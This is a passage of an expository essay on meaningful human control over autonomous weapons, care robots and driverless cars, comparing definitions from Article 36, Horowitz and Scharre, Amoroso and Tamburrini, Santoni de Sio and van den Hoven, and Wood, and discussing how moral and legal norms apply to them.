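# Which moral and legal norms autonomous robots must obey to remain under human control

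## Robots, norms and the demand for human control

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses among actions and acts in the physical world without a person deciding each action. Engineers build such machines for war, medicine and transport. In each field, people expect the machines to follow moral and legal norms and expect humans to stay in control. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers usually call this control "meaningful human control". Their definitions differ, but they share the idea that people must have enough control over a system to remain morally responsible for what it does.

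Autonomous armed drones, healthcare robots and driverless cars show how wide the problem is. A person launches an armed drone over an area, and it then searches for, selects and attacks targets on its own. The operator of such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A healthcare robot may close a wound in an operating theatre while a surgeon looks on, or bring a patient medicine at home and raise the alarm if she falls. A driverless car takes an address from a passenger and does all the driving.

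### What makes a robot autonomous

Autonomy here depends on what the machine does, not on its shape or sophistication. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input". Some of them use no artificial intelligence, Anews notes, while the operator of a remotely operated drone may make every decision about force. It therefore helps to ask which function is autonomous, since a drone can navigate by itself while its crew controls the firing.

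In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow distinguished two uses of the word "autonomous". Often it describes a weapon that a soldier can fire and forget because it finds its own way to the target. Some writers instead use it for a machine that acts on something like its own beliefs, desires and values, and revises them as it learns. A driverless car needs only the first kind of autonomy, and calling it autonomous does not settle who deserves the blame for a crash.

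Engineers and soldiers use the image of a loop to describe degrees of human involvement. A person "in the loop" approves each action before the machine takes it. Someone "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and someone "out of the loop" sets the task and leaves the rest to the machine. Strictly speaking, a machine is not autonomous in the actions that need approval, even if it does a lot by itself between them.

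The crew of the Reaper drone that British forces flew in 2013 were in the loop because they commanded every weapon release, according to a government statement that the British campaign group Article 36 quoted in *Killer Robots* (2013). Airline pilots are on the loop when a collision avoidance system swerves their aircraft away from another, since they can override it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses this case. In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence described how a crew might no longer be in the loop. A drone that looks for a type of target and reports it to a supervisor could, by "only a small technical step", fire based on its own sensors.

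These labels are a poor guide to how much control anyone has. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of an operator whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. This person is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to influence what happens. By contrast, Article 36 mentions ship-mounted anti-missile systems that fire automatically. Defenders of their legality argue that the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it operates. Sometimes, too, nobody can realistically approve each action. Sparrow expected air combat to become too fast for human decisions, and pointed out that an enemy can attack the communication links that oversight depends on.

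### Norms and whom they bind

A norm is a moral or legal standard that requires, forbids or permits something in given circumstances. One norm forbids attacking soldiers who have surrendered. Another requires a surgeon to get the patient's consent, and a third permits an ambulance driver to pass a red light in an emergency.

A legal norm exists because an authority, such as a parliament, a court or the states that signed a treaty, made or recognised it. It applies in a certain territory from a certain date, and a breach usually exposes someone to a penalty or a claim for damages. Moral norms do not depend on enactment. Humiliating a helpless patient would be wrong even in a country that had never banned it or had repealed the ban. People respond to moral breaches with blame and resentment, whether or not a court acts.

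Moral and legal norms overlap a great deal, but each kind includes norms that the other lacks. Killing prisoners, for example, is both a crime and a moral wrong, whereas it can be wrong for a car to creep forward to hurry an elderly pedestrian even though this may break no traffic rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require driverless cars to follow all the traffic rules set by the public authority and some of the unwritten conventions among road users, but possibly not an individual driver's own interpretation of either.

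Norms also differ in how much judgement they leave open. A speed limit is a fixed number, whereas the proportionality rule in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. As Article 36 observed, nobody can state in general where harm becomes excessive, so a commander has to make a moral judgement each time. The Ministry of Defence had called proportionality "difficult for a machine to solve". Article 36 objected to the word "solve", arguing that the rule requires moral agency from people who are free to break it, and that a machine that produced acceptable answers would not supply that. One can accept this point about the law and still want a drone to stay within the rule, but the point does show that the norm may require more than good output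 from the drone.

The addressee of a norm is the person or body it binds. For most legal norms, the addressees are people and organisations. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts particular arms. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, one point the group considered as a possible basis for consensus is that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not machines". The group's *Rolling Text* (2025) likewise places on states the duty not to manufacture or acquire weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In civilian life, the usual addressees are drivers, manufacturers, physicians and hospitals.

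To say that a robot must obey a norm is therefore shorthand for saying that someone bound by the norm must ensure that the robot behaves in a certain way. This shorthand can hide duties that no robot could carry out. For example, commanders must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and one such precaution is deciding not to send a drone at all. Nothing the drone does after launch can fulfill that duty, so a specification that lists only what the drone must do in flight would omit it.

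### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from an argument about British policy. The UK government had told Parliament that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". In April 2013 the group Article 36 compared this promise with the 2011 doctrine note, according to which a drone firing on its own sensors would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. The group complained that the promise excluded very little. Even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in the thin sense that a person sets some parameters of its mission. The group asked the government to commit instead to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

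Article 36 named three requirements for meaningful human control, without claiming that the list was complete. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a given target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group also specifies control over "individual attacks" because, in its view, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration of the target and its surroundings.

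The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. The UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns told the Human Rights Council that human beings should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. In November 2013 diplomats in Geneva received Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), which raised the question of when human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. By May 2014 the phrase was a term of art in the CCW talks, according to the lawyer Masoud Zamani in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025).

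The term "meaningful human control" became less precise over time. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* notes that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so the object of control could be the attack, the weapon system or only its critical functions. The United States has objected to the concept itself, saying that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges" (quoted in Zamani).

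States have not settled the rules for human control of autonomous weapons. The expert group's draft of December 2025 refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In November the members of the treaty agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Someone specifying an armed drone today can therefore work from existing humanitarian law, but no treaty defines how much control is enough.

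The extension to cars and healthcare came mainly from philosophy. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that people had used the concept almost exclusively in the debate about banning weapons, and proposed applying it wherever basic rights such as life and physical integrity are at stake. They argued that traffic accidents and medical treatment can affect a life as much as a military operation does. They set two conditions for control. "Tracking" requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. "Tracing" requires that an outcome can be traced back to a person who understood the system and their own responsibility.

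Only part of the 2013 proposal carries over from weapons to self-driving cars. Requiring a positive human action before each attack is at least conceivable, but a passenger cannot approve every use of the brakes. The concern that somebody should be answerable when a machine does harm still applies.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias raised that concern before the phrase was coined, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer's manual describes what the device will do in normal operation. An operator who follows it can predict the device's behavior, and so takes over both control and responsibility. If the device departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes,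 the manufacturer is responsible.

Learning machines upset this arrangement because the rules they act on can change during use. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns by experiment that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer may have had no way to foresee the new gait. Matthias held that in a growing class of such cases, nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. He called this the responsibility gap. It differs from an ordinary accident, whose costs society already spreads through insurance and taxes, because blame seems fitting but no person can fairly bear it.

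His examples are not equally strong. One is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers. If everyone knows about that limitation beforehand, a wrong diagnosis seems to result from a risk that somebody chose to take. The robot pet is the harder case, and a learning care robot in a patient's home would closely resemble it.

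Sparrow applied this worry to autonomous weapons. He imagined an airborne weapon that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, even though it has not malfunctioned and its orders were clear. The programmers are hard to blame, because they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and in any case a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thought the commanding officer could not be held responsible in the way an artillery officer is for shells that land off target, because once the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders no longer determine what it does. The machine cannot be held responsible either, since responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

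He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear responsibility. In his view, a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

The scope of this argument depends on how autonomous the weapon is. Sparrow himself grouped the weapons of 2007 with other long-range weapons that may go astray. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a responsibility gap that could open with much simpler machines. Programmers might know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Then no one person both understands the machine and expects to answer for it. Better training and a clearer division of duties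 could close this gap, but it is not obvious that they could close Sparrow's.

### Compliance without control, and control without compliance

A robot can follow the rules without being under control, and it can break them while under control. Compliance only means that behaviour does what a norm requires, so a robot can comply by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, until someone checked what it was relying on. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a drone might spare every hospital in a region because the hospitals there have white roofs, and its record would be perfect until it encountered a hospital with a grey roof.

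The opposite case is a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon does what she intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that it is under meaningful human control and that she is culpable for the attack. If she was not in control, it becomes harder to explain why she is to blame, though one may still hesitate over a definition that counts a weapon as under control when it is used for a crime.

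The same thing can happen on an ordinary road. A driverless car may have a fault that would make it speed, but nobody notices because heavy traffic keeps it under the limit for a month. Another car may exceed the limit because an engineer deliberately set it to do so.

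## Choosing a definition of meaningful human control

The verdicts on the white-roofed hospitals and on the commander's unlawful attack both depended on an assumed definition of control, and a different definition could reverse them. Under different definitions, an inspector would examine the moment of firing, what the people involved know, what jobs they do, or how the machine would behave if the facts were different. Nearly all of these definitions come from the debate on weapons, so someone who builds cars or care robots also has to ask which ones still make sense for those machines.

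### A human decision close to every attack

The strictest definition requires an operator to take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack, however carefully the attack was planned. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute this view to the philosopher Peter Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell.

The legal thinking behind this view appears in a think-tank paper by Horowitz and Scharre (2015), *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Asaro derives the requirement from rights to human dignity that he finds in the Geneva Conventions and other documents. On this reading, the law has always required human judgement in each decision to kill, but nobody needed to say so as long as every use of force depended directly on a person.

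The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of researchers, set out a demanding definition in 2014. Under it, a commander must know everything relevant about the target area and its context, and must be able to notice and respond to any changes since the attack was planned. She must think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and what accidental harm it may cause. She must also be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly. To apply this standard, an inspector would look at the operator's display, the time between alert and launch, and the abort command.

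Horowitz and Scharre object that much of accepted warfare would fail a strict definition of meaningful human control. Since the invention of the catapult, soldiers have fired projectiles they could not recall at places they could not fully observe. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets under human supervision, without a person approving each target.

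In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that some versions of the requirement amount to "a ban in disguise" because no weapon could satisfy them while operating autonomously. Campaigners who want a ban may not mind. Wood notes that Human Rights Watch has said openly that only a ban can guarantee human control over individual attacks. But the definition also rules out anti-missile systems that hardly anyone wants to give up, which is more awkward for its defenders.

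The definition does not work well outside war. A surgeon could approve each incision before a robot makes it, but a car that waited for approval before braking would be dangerous.

### Informed use of a machine that people understand

Other definitions focus less on when a person acts than on what she knows. One is Article 36's list of information, positive action and accountability. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, gives a fuller version. It describes technology as a tool that turns a user's intention into an outcome in a particular setting. The user therefore has to understand the outcome she wants, the technology and the setting.

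From this starting point they develop several requirements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and it should fail in a way that limits the damage. Users need accurate information. A person must start the process while that information is still relevant, and someone must be able to intervene in time, though they allow that another machine might do this for very fast systems. Finally, there must be people who know they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

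Predictability in this sense depends on both the machine and how it is used. The same drone becomes less predictable when its commander sends it over a wider area, for longer, or into a more crowded place. A factory certificate therefore cannot establish that a weapon is under control in a particular operation.

Horowitz and Scharre arrive at a similar definition by asking how people control the weapons they already have. They name three components:

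- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the situation.
- Engineers design and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, so that the operators have effective control over its use.

No single person needs to understand the whole operation. One officer may choose a target and another may release the weapon, and each is responsible for their own part, provided that neither trusts the other blindly.

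The two papers disagree about how far removed from an attack the person controlling it may be. Horowitz and Scharre count setting a defensive system's rules of engagement, switching it on and supervising it as control. Roff and Moyes require control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which somebody has to make a legal judgement. In their view, an order from a general far above is not enough, and a weapon may not start another attack unless a person tells it to. They infer this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take care to spare civilians.

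An "attack" has no fixed size. Roff and Moyes concede that one attack can include many uses of force against many objects. They fear that autonomous weapons will broaden the term until commanders no longer know enough about the places their weapons reach, and they want the requirement of human control to prevent this. Wood replies that in international law an attack can be a large concerted effort. He adds that if every strike counted as a separate attack, the requirement could also rule out older munitions that scatter warheads over an area.

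An inspector who adopts an informed-use definition would spend much of the visit asking what the drone mistakes for a tank, who told the operator that the road was clear, and how long ago. The same approach works in a hospital, where a nurse who sends out a robot with medicines can be expected to know what it does when a patient refuses them.

### Control defined by the jobs people must do

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini start from three objections to autonomous weapons and derive from each a role that some human must be able to fill.

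The "fail-safe actor" prevents a malfunction from ending in an attack on civilians or in excessive harm to them. Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, think that people will remain necessary for this even if machines make fewer mistakes overall, because machines make different ones. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a human operator would easily have noticed.

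The "accountability attractor" is a person whom a court could hold criminally responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and everyone around an autonomous weapon may have had neither. Making the state pay for all damage would not solve this, in their view, because compensation does not punish the individual who committed a crime.

The most contested role, the "moral agency enactor", ensures that a decision about someone's life comes from a being capable of moral decisions. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a lethal robot that engages an enemy combatant because of its algorithms is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey is inconsiderate. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this view reduces the choice to take or spare a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy can still decide not to. Reasonable people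 disagree about whether the enemy is wronged when no one was in a position to make that choice.

No single level of human involvement secures all three roles for every weapon. In a 2019 report for ICRAC, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini set out five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. In a later article, they match these levels to missions.

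| Level | Who does what | Where the later article would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the targets and starts any attack | Everywhere, as part of the default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere, as part of the default |
| L3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack | For targets that people picked during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
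| L4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a supervisor can override it | For purely defensive systems that fire at objects such as incoming rockets |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation | Nowhere, unless time and area are so narrow that the choice is really the operator's |

L3 and L4 are allowed only if states have agreed on an exception. Each exception is an if-then rule about the weapon's purpose, where it operates and how it works. For instance, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently orderly environment, a supervisor who can override it is enough. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making favour L1 or L2 because they make the weapon harder to predict.

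The wording of such rules affects which weapons they allow. The 2019 report would have allowed L4 for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, whereas the later article limits it to defence against objects. A gun that protects an occupied base by firing at approaching soldiers would be allowed under the report's wording but not under the article's.

The British Brimstone missile shows how fine the distinctions become. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. The operator must believe the box contains valid targets, or the missile would be wasted. Amoroso and Tamburrini still find human control incomplete because the missile selects what to hit, and they would not grant it an exception. They point out that the Royal Air Force had Brimstone modified because its autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The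 new version let a person select the target with a laser.

Even the right level of human control on paper can fail in practice, because people tend to trust machines too much, especially when their only task is to override a decision the machine has already made. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want operators to be able to understand how a weapon processes data and to be given reasons for its targeting choices. They also want operators to be taught where the weapon is likely to fail.

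### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their definition from the philosophy of moral responsibility. A person can cause something without controlling it in the way responsibility requires, as when a drug makes her do it. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called the control that responsibility requires "guidance control".

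Their theory is compatibilist, which means that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. This suits the subject of robots because, if responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, people might easily conclude that it disappears whenever someone hands a decision to a machine.

Guidance control has two conditions. The first is that the process leading to the action must be "moderately reason-responsive". It must let the person recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and act on them, over a broad enough range of circumstances. For example, a man with agoraphobia sees someone in the street who needs help and agrees that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes that extremely hard. He can recognise the reason but cannot act on it. Fischer and Ravizza ask about other circumstances only to find out what the actual process is like, so the person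 need not be able to bring those circumstances about.

The other condition is that the process must be the agent's own. She must see that her choices affect the world and that others may blame or praise her for them, and she must base these beliefs on suitable evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin satisfies the condition, since she knows she is relying on the coin and cannot blame it for the outcome. A brainwashed person fails it even if his behaviour responds to reasons, because those reasons are someone else's.

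Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process beyond the human head to include the robot a person acts through. Reason-responsiveness then becomes tracking, and ownership becomes tracing. The word "system" covers more than the machine. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that for a driverless car it includes the operators, surrounding traffic, and the legal and political arrangements for the road.

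#### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to say what tracking requires. For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While you are making coffee, rain stops the match and the BBC shows the previous year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer win, and conclude that he is this year's champion. Later the match resumes and he does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but it was not knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

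A targeting system can face the same test. Let P stand for "there are children at the target". Then tracking the facts requires both of the following:

- If P were true and the commander used the system, it would indicate that children were present.
- If P were false and the commander used the system, it would not indicate that children were present.

Both statements are about what would happen, so even a perfect track record cannot establish them. They do not rule out machine learning or other probabilistic methods, but someone has to decide how much reliability is enough.

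The system must track the moral reasons of the relevant people as well as the facts, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change. If the commander thought the figures at the target were children but then learned they were young men carrying explosives, she might have a new reason to attack, and the system would have to allow for the new plan. Kozlovski notes that "reasons" in this literature include goals, plans, intentions, values and norms.

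The classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background shows why the "if" matters. It correctly labelled wolves in their usual photographs, as a system that tracks wolves must. But such a system must also tell wolves from huskies in many different settings, and the classifier could not do so reliably once the background changed.

#### Tracing

Tracing starts from the way we assign blame in cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been incapable of driving safely at the time, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. With robots, a different person may have made the earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand,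 or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

This gives users a duty before anything goes wrong. A pilot should check, or have others check, whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he neglects to check and the systems later prevent him from doing it, he is responsible because of that earlier failure. Designers have a matching duty to make such checks possible.

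According to Kozlovski, the framework deliberately leaves open whether someone must understand a system's inner logic or only how it usually behaves. It does rule out convenient scapegoats. After an Uber test vehicle killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, merely declaring the safety driver responsible would not have satisfied the tracing condition. A person in that role needs suitable training and a technically realistic chance to act.

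### One drone under four definitions

Suppose a drone patrols a road for a month, looking for enemy tanks. Whenever its software identifies one, a light comes on in a control room, a supervisor presses a button and the drone fires. She sees no image and knows nothing about the road. The drone hits eleven tanks and nothing else, and every strike is lawful.

A near-time decision must involve some thought about the target, as ICRAC's standards require. If it were simply a human act that starts the attack, the drone would count as under control, since the supervisor presses the button seconds before each shot. Hardly anyone would accept that, and Horowitz and Scharre cite Asaro when they present the button and the light as a case in which control is far from meaningful. The supervisor gives the target no thought, even though a log would show that she pressed the button promptly each time.

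The supervisor fails the informed-use definitions too, but someone else may meet them. A commander might have picked the road because civilians had left the area, known what the sensors confuse with tanks, and switched the drone on. By Horowitz and Scharre's standard, this could amount to control even if the supervisor contributed nothing. Roff and Moyes would want a legal judgement on each attack, and eleven strikes over a month can hardly count as one attack.

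The arrangement looks like L3 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale because a person approves every target, but she can fill none of the three roles. She would not notice a school bus, she could tell a court that she had no idea what she was firing at, and she never considered whether anyone should die. Having a better-informed commander does not solve this, because without real approval the arrangement drops to L5.

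An inspector applying the tracking and tracing conditions would look beyond the control room. They would put a bulldozer on the road, then a tank whose crew is surrendering, and see whether the drone fires. If the drone had hit only tanks because nothing else used the road, it resembles the wolf classifier and is not under control. If it holds its fire in both tests, and somebody understood the drone and accepted responsibility for it, it meets both conditions and would still meet them with the button disconnected.

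So the definitions largely agree about the supervisor and disagree about whether good control elsewhere can make up for her.

### Control with nobody in the loop

Wood thinks it can. He defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch, provided people have limited beforehand what the weapons can do.

Some limits on what a weapon can do are physical. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away. Other limits come from the choice of time and place. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from farm or construction machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or send it out at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still out. They then set the targeting parameters, such as which sensor readings must coincide before it fires. Each step rules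 out some outcomes and makes the weapon follow its users' intentions more closely.

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that control belongs in the policy loop. A weapon that people use in this way is "will-extending", whereas a "will-offloading" system replaces human will. Wood observes that anti-tank mines and long-range artillery also act at a distance in time or space, and that few people think this alone puts them beyond control.

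Wood also attacks the tracking condition. His example is a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers from the cold. The owner had a moral reason to keep the room warm, but the thermostat could not track it. Wood argues that the owner still controlled the thermostat but was forgetful. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with criminal negligence.

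The example does show that tracking is too strict a requirement if the device must meet it alone. A defender of tracking can reply that the system includes the owner, who could have changed the setting that morning. On that reading, the owner and thermostat together could have responded to the colleague's illness, and the owner's failure to do so is a reason to blame him. This makes the two accounts more similar, but it also makes it harder to say where the system ends.

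A more practical worry is that commanders may not be able to know enough in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raised it against an earlier argument by the lawyer Mark Roorda that NATO's targeting procedures can keep autonomous weapons under control with no operator involved in the attack itself. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general must consider before launch, which includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could hijack the software, and how well the operators are trained. A procedure can require all these assessments even if nobody is able to make them.

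Amoroso and Tamburrini state the difficulty more precisely, using a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she did not. To know she has this control, she must know that the real battlefield is similar to the one she has in mind. The Israeli Harpy can circle for up to nine hours in search of radar transmitters, during which the enemy may move a transmitter next to a school.

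Wood has partly allowed for this. He calls for narrow limits in time and space, with more precautions the longer and farther a weapon operates, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also assumes users act in good faith. Under these conditions his case is persuasive, and it applies equally well to a delivery robot confined to one hospital corridor. But it is little help with the machines that originally caused the most concern, such as Matthias's robot pet, which learned its dangerous gallop after it was sold.

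### Is the term too vague to use?

In his article for the Lieber Institute, Zamani argued that meaningful human control has yet to provide a clear and enforceable standard. He traces the confusion to the original 2013 paper, in which Article 36 first asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, then used the same phrase to define the weapons the government should promise never to develop. More recent lists of requirements mix legal duties with technical features. For example, requiring that humans be able to deactivate the system makes little sense for a munition that nobody can recall, even though it is fairly easy to hold the person who launched it to account. It is also unclear whether meaningful human control would forbid software from replacing the staff officers who plan an operation, or would only require an off switch.

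Zamani would keep "meaningful human control" as a structural framework for legal reviews, design standards and monitoring, but would not use it to judge decisions on the battlefield. That limit has a drawback, because a review that ends before deployment cannot show whether the supervisor knew what was on the road that day.

Roff and Moyes answer the charge of vagueness by saying that the word "meaningful" mainly indicates that policymakers still have to work out what kind of control is necessary. That is a fair description of a negotiation, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to design a system now. A better reply is that the objection applies more to the phrase than to the definitions. An inspector can find out, for example, whether an operator knows that her drone confuses bulldozers with tanks. Armies also already apply a standard as open as "excessive" harm to civilians.

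Kozlovski counts the philosophers Scott Robbins and Jovana Davidovic among those who find the concept vague or contested. Robbins objects that the term has many incompatible meanings, and the drone case supports his objection. Amoroso and Tamburrini see some benefit in this "constructive ambiguity", because it gives states with opposed positions a common language. But two companies that both promise meaningful human control may mean different things by it, so a specification should name the definition it uses.

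Davidovic demands that we first settle what control is for, and the answer does change the requirements. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school that values control as a means of complying with the laws of war, and another that treats it as a separate duty. The first school doesn't require a human decision before each shot if the weapon can be used lawfully without one. The second may insist on that decision even if the machine would make fewer mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly meet Davidovic's demand, since each role they assign to human control serves a stated purpose, and they can relax the requirements for anti-missile systems because those systems don't target people.

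Kozlovski's own criticism of tracking and tracing is that the relevant reasons may not favour any one action. For example, there may be good reason for a care robot to stay and watch a frail patient and good reason for it to leave her alone as she asked, with neither clearly stronger. Tracking requires the robot to respond to the relevant reasons, but in such a case this does not tell its designer what the robot should do, so people must decide beforehand how to treat it.

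### Where norms enter the definitions

The near-time definition does not require the human's decisions to comply with any norm. Its supporters demand a human decision because of norms, but an officer who knowingly orders every strike on a hospital still meets the definition. Wood also does not require the machine itself to follow norms. He notes that no rule of international law requires a weapon to track reasons, and that the duties fall on the people who use it.

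In the informed-use definitions, norms determine what people need to know. Horowitz and Scharre require an operator to have enough information to judge whether her action is lawful, so a change in the law can change what her display has to show. Amoroso and Tamburrini go further by describing a fail-safe actor whose whole task is to prevent breaches of humanitarian law.

Only tracking makes the robot's own response to norms a condition of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this makes control "norm-dependent". To judge whether a robot is under control, someone must first specify which reasons are relevant, whose they are and how responsive the robot must be. A driverless car, for example, need not be able to follow the laws of armed conflict, and a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

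This makes tracking and tracing the most useful definition for someone who has to specify norms in more than one field, as long as tracking applies to the robot together with its users and surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Wood's advice to keep an anti-tank weapon away from farms is very similar. The questions from the informed-use definitions help establish whether anyone meets the tracing condition.

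A drawback of this definition is that disputes about norms become disputes about control. Two inspectors could agree on everything a car did, and would have done in other circumstances, but disagree about whether it is under control because only one of them thinks it should let buses pull out.

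## Drawing up the norms and settling their conflicts

An engineer cannot program "the relevant moral reasons" that tracking refers to, so someone has to decide whose reasons count and turn them into norms. A robot or a person must be able to carry out each norm, and the list needs a way to handle conflicts between norms.

### Whose reasons count

Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio introduce a "proximity scale" of reasons, which the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp discusses in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). In their example, a car steers right, and its driver may want to leave the motorway because she is going home, where she plans to go to bed early so that she can do well at work the next day. All of these reasons explain why the car should turn. Near reasons, such as the intention to steer right, are usually simpler and closer in time to what the car does. Distant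 reasons, such as the plan to get home safely, explain the car's behaviour more generally.

The scale also includes the reasons of people other than the driver. Traffic law reflects a legislature's reasons and constrains every driver's plans. A car that follows its driver's every movement can therefore still fail to track reasons that it should.

The scale helps to spot such omissions. A partly automated car that hands back control whenever the driver touches the wheel responds very well to her near reasons, but if it carries on at full speed after she falls asleep, it fails to respond to her more distant reason of arriving alive. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple policy in which the car follows a near reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. In one of their stories, a car pulls over at the scene of an accident against its driver's will, because the duty to rescue is more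 distant than his wish to go home. They add that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

Their caution is justified, since a reason's distance from an action is a poor guide to its importance. The driver's ambition to do well at work is further from the act of driving than her intention to brake for a child, yet nobody would want the ambition to take priority. The scale can help people collect reasons for the list, but they need another way to rank them.

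### Facts that count, and what people have in mind

Veluwenkamp thinks that writing about tracking uses "reasons" too broadly and that this mistake has practical consequences. One group, for example, counts "any factor that can motivate and explain human behavior" as a reason.

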